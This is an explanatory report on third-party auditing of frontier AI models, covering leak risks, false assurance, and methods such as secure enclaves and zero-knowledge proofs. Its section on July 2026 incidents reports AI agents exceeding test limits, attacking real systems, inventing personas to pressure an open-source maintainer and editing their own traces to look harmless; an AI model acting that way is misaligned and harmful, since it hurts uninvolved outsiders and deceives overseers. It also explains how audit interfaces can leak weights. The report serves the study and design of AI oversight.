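For a layer that takes in 10,000 numbers, that means 10,000 records. To rebuild a whole model this way, an auditor would have to copy out at least as many numbers as the model has weights, often hundreds of billions, so a developer that monitors how much data leaves its interface has a good chance of noticing.

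Trade secrets are much easier to carry, because a useful training method might fit into a few sentences that an auditor can remember. Auditors learn such things through outside-the-box access, so an embedded evaluator who spends months among a developer's staff is a more likely source of a leak than someone who runs tests remotely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluators, who said AI companies fear losing secrets this way. The companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Neither measure does much to stop an evaluator who changes jobs a year later from using what they remember about which approaches failed.

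Companies find it hard to keep their secrets from auditors because auditors often need that same information. An auditor who wants to know whether training rewarded deception has to examine the reward signals, which a rival would also like to see. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

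The people accused in the best-known alleged leak to an auditor worked for the developer. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They were accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

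Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigators. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three published a joint letter on October 8 denying any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

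Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Wang's case seems to have been about something else. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked.

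OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told the broadcaster that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

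On this evidence, outsiders can't tell whether anyone leaked anything. Both sides may be sincere. An employee whose job is to explain an incident to auditors has to decide repeatedly what to tell them, and if the company hasn't made clear what is allowed, the employee can share too much in good faith. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its own staff committed the breach, and no one in the reports accuses METR of misusing what it received.

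The dispute can do damage whoever is right. The three wrote that their abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang thought that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Auditors depend on conversations with employees to learn which documents to ask for. The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. In November it named METR as one of its first embedded evaluators, so it did not cut ties, but this doesn't show how freely its employees now talk.

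### Accidents with unprotected models

Testers often have the developer's cyber safeguards switched off when they measure how well a model can hack, so that the filters don't affect the results. A dishonest tester could use the same access to attack a real target without seeing the model's weights or activations. In July 2026, two organisations unintentionally caused models they were testing to attack real targets. Neither was conducting a full audit as Brundage and colleagues define it, but an auditor would need the same access to run the same tests.

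The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was running a routine evaluation in which AI agents had to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It tested seven models on two networks, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately disabled the cyber safeguards, which it may do as a trusted testing partner, and left the agents connected to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

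In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates shouldn't be read as general properties of the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

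In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the volunteers or staff who decide which changes to accept. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

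The two actions by OpenAI's model were less dramatic. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model used a login credential that the other company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack software reachable from the internet. The software was meant for the test network, and the set-up didn't work.

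AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents had been out of bounds since July 25, so bystanders were exposed for up to three days. AISI informed OpenAI on August 3.

AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. The instructions listed systems that were off limits but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, and its general security tools detected the traffic only afterwards. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models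 and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Since then AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an agent, and is checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It said it intended METR to carry out an independent review.

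Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, ran a scenario to see whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recounts that its engineers gave the imaginary company a name they believed was unused. The name matched a real internet domain. The test was supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. They extracted credentials and got into a live production database. In one run, a model went to another site with a similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted publicly.

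Irregular thinks the models mistook the site for part of the exercise. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI says the models had been told they had no internet access, so a website they could reach would have looked simulated. AISI's incident is harder to explain as a mix-up, because the agent researched real maintainers and invented people to deceive them. Still, AISI could not say in its first account how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

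The real site lacked several common protections, and Irregular concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model. Such escapes are hard to catch in testing. Irregular usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a release, and the escapes occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security monitoring helps little because the models are supposed to attack things, so nearly everything they do looks suspicious. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real escape.

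Irregular disabled the scenario, went through the logs and had the affected parties notified. It has expanded manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time, and to agree the details of each test more clearly with customers. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

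These accounts come from the testers and a developer, and all three organisations had reputations to protect. But the accounts agree on the main facts, and AISI's includes admissions that a purely defensive report would probably have left out. The people at risk in both accidents were outsiders who had never agreed to be part of a test. Neither accident required access to the model's internals, so restricting testers to black-box access would not have prevented them. Limiting what the tested model could reach would have helped far more.

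### False assurance

An audit can also do harm if the auditor reaches the wrong verdict. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public or regulators unjustified trust in a system and deters the scrutiny it would otherwise get. A developer can use such an audit to look responsible without spending much on safety.

An honest auditor may lack the necessary access or skill, and dependence on the developer can bias even a capable one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts who spoke to Reuters considered this a threat to evaluators' independence. Even without bribes or lies, an auditor whose next engagement depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to phrase a bad finding gently or postpone a difficult question.

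The earlier calculation for models that recognise a test also applies to auditors. Suppose a careful audit catches 90% of unsafe models, but the auditor's dependence on the developer turns one bad finding in five into a pass. An unsafe model then passes 28% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.6 instead of ten. Someone reading the audit can't observe this bias and may well still multiply the odds by ten.

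Unlike the other harms, false assurance becomes more likely as the developer restricts the auditor. Fewer documents, shorter visits and tighter control of the report reduce the chance of a leak, but they also make the auditor more likely to miss a fault or fail to disclose it. The developer has a strong reason to prevent leaks because it is the first to be hurt by them. A mistaken pass mostly hurts users and the public, who take no part in negotiating the terms of the audit and may not learn of the mistake until something goes wrong.

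### How much risk auditors add

Casper and colleagues argue that AI auditors could pose about the same risk of leaks as a developer's own employees, if they faced enforcement similar to that for financial auditors. Financial auditors routinely see confidential information, under contracts, professional standards and laws against exploiting it. Employees may even be more likely to spread know-how, because AI companies constantly try to hire each other's researchers.

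At least one public allegation of this kind concerns an employee, though it is no better established than the one against OpenAI's researchers. Gizmodo relayed a report that a senior figure at the startup Thinking Machines had shared confidential information with rivals before leaving for OpenAI. The claim came from unnamed sources close to the startup, and an OpenAI executive wrote in a memo that OpenAI did not share the startup's concerns.

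Casper and colleagues' argument depends on enforcement. They say that without outside legal structures, it's unclear whether a developer could get on-site auditors to follow its rules as reliably as its staff do. An employee who leaks could lose a salary and perhaps valuable shares, while a visiting auditor may have much less to lose. Several of the researchers also worked at Apollo Research, which benefits from wider access.

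The comparison also needs to account for numbers, because auditors come on top of employees and do not replace them. Suppose $N$ employees know a secret and each leaks it in a given year with a small probability $p$, and that $m$ auditors each leak it with probability $q$. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1-p)^N(1-q)^m \approx Np + mq.$$

Auditors therefore increase the risk by a fraction of roughly $mq/Np$. If 1,000 employees already know the secret, six auditors who are as trustworthy as employees, a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, add 0.6% to the risk. Each auditor would have to be about 167 times as likely to leak as an employee to double the risk. But if only 30 employees know the secret, six equally trustworthy auditors add 20%. So the claim that auditors add little risk is much stronger for information shared widely within a company than for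 its most closely held secrets.

This simple model leaves out some dangers on the auditors' side. An auditor who works for several developers can carry ideas between them, and a single break-in at the auditing firm could expose all of its clients. The model also leaves out accidents, where the comparison is more favourable to outside testers. The most serious incident of the summer, the Hugging Face break-in, began in OpenAI's own testing, so moving risky tests in-house would not have prevented it.

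There is little evidence about deliberate misuse by outside auditors. The July incidents were accidents, and OpenAI made its accusations against its own staff, so none of them is a confirmed case of an outside auditor stealing or selling anything. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it never happens, because deep access is so new that few outsiders have had the opportunity, a competent thief would try not to be noticed, and a developer might prefer to settle the matter quietly. Even 30 deep engagements without a leak would be statistically compatible with a leak rate of one in ten.

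Developers also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. Casper and colleagues observe that an audit can expose disappointing performance, vulnerabilities or careless management, which can damage a company's reputation and possibly create legal liability. A developer that wants to avoid this can give security as its reason for limiting access. Reuters adds that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, which makes a bad report more damaging. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks said that by October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, arguing that findings could reveal trade secrets.

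Developers' fear of losing secrets to auditors may be well founded even if they have a motive to exaggerate it, because they have valuable secrets and determined rivals. The safeguards a developer asks for are probably better evidence of what worries it than that motive is. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once protects secrets without affecting the findings. Control over publication protects secrets too, but it also lets the developer bury an embarrassing result, and readers of the published report can't tell whether the missing information was secret or embarrassing.

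## Ways to let an auditor examine a model without holding a copy

A developer can protect its weights without controlling the auditor's report. It can keep the weights on machines it trusts and let the auditor work on them there, under conditions that make copying difficult. The methods range from an ordinary online interface to cryptographic proofs. With each of them, the auditor and the developer still have to take something on trust, though what that is varies a lot.

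### Research interfaces

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general idea. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a model and its user that limits how the user can use, modify or reproduce the model. Shevlane argues from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Once developers hand over the file, they can't take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. If they keep the file and only let people use the model, they can make users log in, monitor what they do, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

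Sharing only part of the file is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute had a complete working copy.

Shevlane wrote mostly about customers, but also suggested letting academics test the inner workings of private models remotely. In such an audit, the auditor sends a request over the internet, for example to run 500 prompts and return the activations of one layer. The developer's software checks that the request is of a permitted type, runs the prompts on the developer's own machines, and sends back the results. The auditor has to trust that the results came from the right model, and the developer that the results of permitted requests can't be combined to copy it. Casper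 and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an early, narrow example, since customers could retrain the model without seeing its weights.

The developer still has to decide which requests to permit. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, suggest "minimal sufficient access", meaning only as much as the research needs. This rule is sensible for a researcher with a fixed experiment but suits an auditor less well, because an auditor who finds something odd partway through may need a kind of access that nobody anticipated at the start.

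Remote access also gives outsiders new ways to reach the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the threats by how much capability and intent each requires. Their ranking runs from a state breaking into the evaluation systems to steal weights down to somebody accidentally posting an access key in public. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends access that expires, which would limit the damage from a leaked key.

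Tlaie and Farrell also suggest limiting how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to copy it. But the same limit would hinder an honest auditor who wants activations. If a layer produces 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each, one gigabyte holds that layer's activations for 50,000 tokens, or a hundred conversations of 500 tokens.

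### Why withholding the weights is not enough

A limit on volume matters because an interface that never returns a weight can still give the weights away, as the algebra in the previous section showed. The smallest case needs only two requests. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by this secret grid of weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The interface lets the auditor choose an input and see its product with the layer's weight matrix $W$. For the input $(1,0)$ it returns $(2,3)$, the first column of $W$. For $(0,1)$ it returns $(5,-1)$, the second column, so the auditor now has every weight in the layer.

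Blocking those two inputs wouldn't help. The input $(1,1)$ returns $(7,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ returns $(-3,4)$. Half their sum is the first column, and half their difference is the second. Any two inputs work if neither is a multiple of the other. In a real model the auditor chooses the text rather than the numbers that reach an inner layer, but those numbers will vary enough if the auditor sends enough varied text.

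So a rule that no weights may leave the building is too weak, and it is also too strict because a few weights on their own are nearly harmless. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers need a process for objecting to specific requests from auditors and getting a ruling on each one.

The lie-detecting probes described earlier would make a good test case. They read the model's logits (its output scores) and the hidden layer nearest the output. In most language models, little more than one matrix multiplication separates the two, so an auditor who records enough of both can work out the weights in between, and the developer could reasonably object. The auditor could reply that these weights are a small part of the model, or offer to run the probe on the developer's machines and take away only the result. Whoever settles the dispute needs to understand both the audit and how the weights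 could be extracted, and shouldn't work for either side.

Disputes over access also need to be resolved quickly. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid escalation and independent mediation so that disputes don't hold up audits. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Some such penalty seems necessary, because an evaluator who has a week with a model loses most disputes simply by waiting for an answer.

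### Writing the test on a mock model

Auditors need less raw data if they can send their analysis to the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query" interface for this purpose, an idea they take from OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, open-source software for working with other people's private data and models. The method has four steps:

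1. The developer prepares a mock model or dataset, which has the same format as the real one but contains nothing secret.
2. The auditor gets complete access to the mock and uses it to write and debug a test.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer checks what it does and what it would return.
4. The developer runs the approved code on the real model or data and sends back the result.

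EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined tried this on a language model's private training data. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the evaluator used mock data to learn what the query could contain, and never had direct read access to the real data. The demonstration was mainly about the method rather than the findings.

The developer's main protection is that the result can be very small. Malicious code could hide weights in the digits of a test score, but a 64-bit score has room for only eight one-byte weights, so stealing a model with 100 billion weights would take 12.5 billion scores. A short secret, such as the instructions for grading a model's answers during training, would take far fewer scores to steal, so somebody still has to read the code.

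Developers can also add noise to the results. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, describes queries with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A randomised query $M$ meets the limit $\varepsilon$ if, for every set of possible answers $A$,

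$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A].$$

For a count of records with some property, random noise with a typical size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. The $\varepsilon$ values of successive queries add up, so the data owner sets a total budget. If ten queries share a budget of 1 equally, each gets $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and each count is off by about 10.

An error of 10 won't stop an auditor from telling whether two million or three million documents are in Spanish, but it can hide a single illegal image or planted backdoor example, because differential privacy is designed to hide single records. This protection works best for questions about totals, and many audit questions concern rare exceptions, so the case study goes too far in concluding that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI.

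Mock models also don't help an auditor find faults in the real model, only check that the code runs. Researchers studying a model's internals usually look at a result, are surprised by it, and try something else, but with this method every new attempt needs another review. The reviewer also learns exactly what the auditor is looking for.

### Secure rooms

An auditor who needs to follow up on surprises can work at the developer's offices. The developer provides a computer with full access to the model but no way to send data out. The auditor brings in tools, runs any analysis, and leaves with notes and conclusions, which the developer may check for secrets. Casper and colleagues think working on site could be more flexible and efficient than using an online interface, though travel and supervision cost more.

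The precedent for secure rooms is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. This shows that secretive organisations can let outsiders in. But secure rooms are riskier for AI companies than the comparison suggests, because an AI auditor can memorise a training method and leave with it, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly account for physical material.

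The inspectors also have the backing of treaties. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to any remote method but called it "currently unfeasible" in 2025, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime, which the on-site work at OpenAI in 2026 has since confirmed.

Brundage and colleagues describe some safeguards from other industries. When one company considers buying another, it often appoints a "clean team" whose members may read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an unfair advantage. An audit firm could keep people who have seen one developer's training methods off its work for that developer's rivals. The firm can also divide an audit into compartments so that no auditor sees everything. This limits what one person can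 leak, but it also makes it harder to notice when two innocent-looking facts are inconsistent.

The auditor has to trust the developer too. Brundage and colleagues say that a secure environment should stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. That is hard to guarantee when the developer owns the room and set up the computer.

### Protected hardware

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory while it works, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. It is meant to let two parties use the same computer without trusting its owner. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of phones, which use such hardware to protect fingerprints and other biometric data.

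The auditor relies on attestation to learn what software the enclave is running, since encryption alone wouldn't reveal this. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. To know what that software does, the auditor or someone it trusts must also rebuild it from public source code and get the same hashes.

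Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) built an audit procedure on this in *Double Blind Evals*. It is meant to hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer.

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the machine off.
2. Both sides request the signed hashes and check them.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code, all through encrypted connections.
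4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only commands from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Both sides still have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against them, and that the chip has no exploitable flaw. Researchers have broken enclaves before, for instance with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

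#### What the prototypes cost

The 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI mentioned earlier was tiny. The participants used an old public model, GPT-2, in place of Anthropic's own, and tested it on five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing the test and agreeing on it.

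*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The audit was slow and expensive because it ran in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
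|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the GPU. At these speeds, 50,000 tokens take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU rather than from the protection, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

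Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it to 4 bits per weight. The enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. The lower test score suggests that they are not entirely alike.

An auditor could repeat the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers to avoid relying on any single one. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves. If the auditor requires all three to agree, the attacker must break all of them to produce a false result, which has a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. But the attacker can steal the weights by breaking just one, and the probability of that rises from 5% with a single enclave to $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, with three.

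In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test to use both a company's proprietary model and an outsider's secret questions. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. This settles the doubt of Tlaie and Farrell, who said in 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

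Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the evaluators' questions. The technical paper qualifies that claim. The engineers couldn't run the model with open-source components alone, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code in the enclave that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its hashes, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

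An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. The set-up probably gave AVERI good protection against its questions leaking accidentally into Google's training data, which is a common problem, but it gave much weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat. Google took less risk, because its weights never left its own cloud.

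The pilot also used the enclave for black-box testing, in which the auditor submits questions and receives answers. An auditor could instead submit code that reads the model's activations, if the developer approved it, but the pilot doesn't show how willing a developer would be to approve such code.

The extra computing that enclaves require is unlikely to decide whether companies adopt them. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing the chipmaker Nvidia. They say the main obstacle is now drafting legal agreements and reviewing code. Scale is another problem, because the pilot ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13. A cluster also gives attackers more to observe, since the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

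### Zero-knowledge proofs

Auditors who don't want to trust a chip manufacturer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind auditor might hold two balls that look identical to her, while a developer says that one is red and the other green. The auditor hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The developer can always tell whether she swapped them if the colours differ, but otherwise he has to guess, and the chance that he guesses right 20 times in a row is $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. The auditor is eventually convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

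*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a procedure called ZKAUDIT. The developer trains a model and publishes hashes of the weights and the training data, which commit the developer to both without revealing them. It also publishes a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor then requests a calculation, such as a count of copyrighted documents. The developer runs it in private and returns the answer, with a proof that it ran the requested calculation on the committed weights and data. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

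This kind of proof reveals less than any other method here, and it could provide the evidence about training that Brundage and colleagues require for their higher assurance levels. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that the proof usually keeps only the model private. The test data are part of the public statement, so the developer could prepare for the test. The auditor can prevent this by revealing the questions only after the developer has published a hash of the weights, but each set of questions then works only once.

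The bigger obstacle is computing power. A zero-knowledge proof has to cover the arithmetic inside the model, and a single answer from a large model takes trillions of operations. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) judged that available systems were far from handling the largest language models efficiently, even with special hardware. Schnabl and colleagues described one such method as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave, which was itself slow, and *Proof-of-Guardrail* still treated the computation required as prohibitive in March 2026. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, has the same problem, and Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

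### Choosing between the methods

The ratings for theft risk and flexibility in this table are rough judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Risk of weight theft | Flexibility for the auditor | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Moderate, depends on which requests are allowed and how many | Limited to what the developer offers | Low per request once built | Narrow versions in commercial use |
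| Mock model, then the real one | Low if results are small | Wide choice of tests, but slow to follow up | Staff time to review each test | Demonstrated on private training data |
| Secure room | Low if devices stay inside | High | Travel, supervision and space | Site visits under way, with restricted access |
| Protected hardware | Low unless the chip or software has a flaw | Any code that both sides approve | Under 5% extra computing with protected GPUs, plus legal and review work | Piloted on one small proprietary model |
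| Zero-knowledge proof | Very low | Low, calculations must be fixed in advance | Orders of magnitude more computing | Small models only |

The methods that protect the weights best give the auditor the least freedom to explore, so a serious audit would probably combine several. An auditor could look for problems in a secure room, turn what it finds into a fixed test, and run that test in an enclave on every later version of the model. The enclave tests would become much cheaper if companies and auditors agreed on standard code and contracts. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use the results to inform voluntary standards.

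### Memories and missing models

None of these methods can stop an auditor from remembering what they learn, and an audit would be pointless if the auditor took nothing away from it. Enclaves and proofs can limit what the auditor learns to a few scores, but those scores cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask beforehand. An auditor who reads internal reports and talks to staff learns far more, and encryption can't protect what they learn that way, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality terms and the auditor's character.

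The developer can also supply the wrong model. An enclave can prove that a file with a certain hash produced a certain test result, but not that customers are using the same file. *Trust from afar*, a paper on checking models remotely, concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out the developer switching models during the audit, and proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response.

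Schnabl and colleagues' more practical answer is to run the public service in enclaves too. The enclave holding the model compares the model's hash with the one in the published audit and will not start if they differ. Customers get a signed record that links their question and the answer to the audited model. The developer would have to move its whole service onto protected hardware, and customers would have to check the records or pay someone to do it.

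Even that covers only the models the developer chooses to submit. A company could have its public model audited in an enclave, serve exactly that model to every customer, and keep a stronger one for its own staff. All the signatures would still be valid, so the auditor would need compute accounting or a tip from an employee to find the stronger model.

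## Approved lists: who is admitted and who decides

Encryption can't control what an auditor remembers, so somebody has to decide which auditors to trust. An approved list, or whitelist, names the only auditors who may receive privileged access, such as access to a model's internals or training records. Everyone else gets the same access as the public.

An approved list differs from open application, accreditation and licensing. Under open application, anyone may request access for a particular piece of work, and someone judges each request on its merits. Accreditation is a recognised body's finding that an auditor is competent and independent, but it doesn't oblige a developer to give that auditor access. A licence is conditional legal permission to audit, which a regulator can withdraw. A regulator could combine these, for instance by listing only accredited auditors. A developer that always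 invites the same few organisations and never explains why has an informal approved list.

### Criteria for admission

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission chooses outside experts to evaluate AI models on its behalf. These experts must meet the conditions in *Article 68* of the EU's AI Act, which include particular expertise in AI and independence from every AI provider.

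"Expertise in AI" is too broad to be much use as a test of competence, because different audits need different skills. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) matches reviews of a company's governance with compliance auditors, and adversarial tests of a model with machine-learning engineers and specialists in the danger concerned, such as chemical weapons. Admitting auditors for a particular kind of work would make more sense than admitting them for audits in general.

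The Commission has to assess whether an expert "has in place or has access to" suitable protocols for protecting information. Because access is enough, a small group could qualify by working in someone else's secure room. But these protocols cover secrets, and after the accidents of July 2026 it also seems worth checking whether an auditor can contain the models it tests. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, would presumably have passed most confidentiality tests when they happened.

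Independence is harder to define. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires that an independent external evaluator have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. An evaluator paid a flat fee for one audit would probably qualify, and one that gets most of its income from the developer probably would not, but the definition doesn't specify what percentage of income is too much.

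An auditor also shouldn't have close ties to the developer's rivals. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation, and with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months, but these contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone. This is probably wise, because the auditors who know most about frontier models gained that knowledge by working with the companies that develop them. A strict ban on recent contracts would exclude all four assessors that OpenAI chose in November.

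Some of those who approve auditors also consider nationality or security clearance. Stein and colleagues recommend clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, because auditors may learn dangerous ways to misuse such models. Requiring clearances shrinks the pool of auditors and tends to exclude foreigners. Anthropic initially limited access to its Mythos model to American organisations and AISI. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that this put them at a disadvantage.

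### How many auditors to admit

A longer list makes it likelier that somebody finds a flaw and likelier that somebody leaks a secret. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, each auditor has a 40% chance of finding it, and each has a 1% chance of leaking something important. If $n$ auditors work independently,

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - 0.6^n, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1 - 0.99^n.$$

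Going from five auditors to ten raises the chance of finding the flaw from 92% to 99% and the chance of a leak from 5% to 10%. The sixth auditor adds about three percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and one to the chance of a leak. The ninth is the first to add more to the chance of a leak (0.9 points) than to the chance of finding the flaw (0.7 points).

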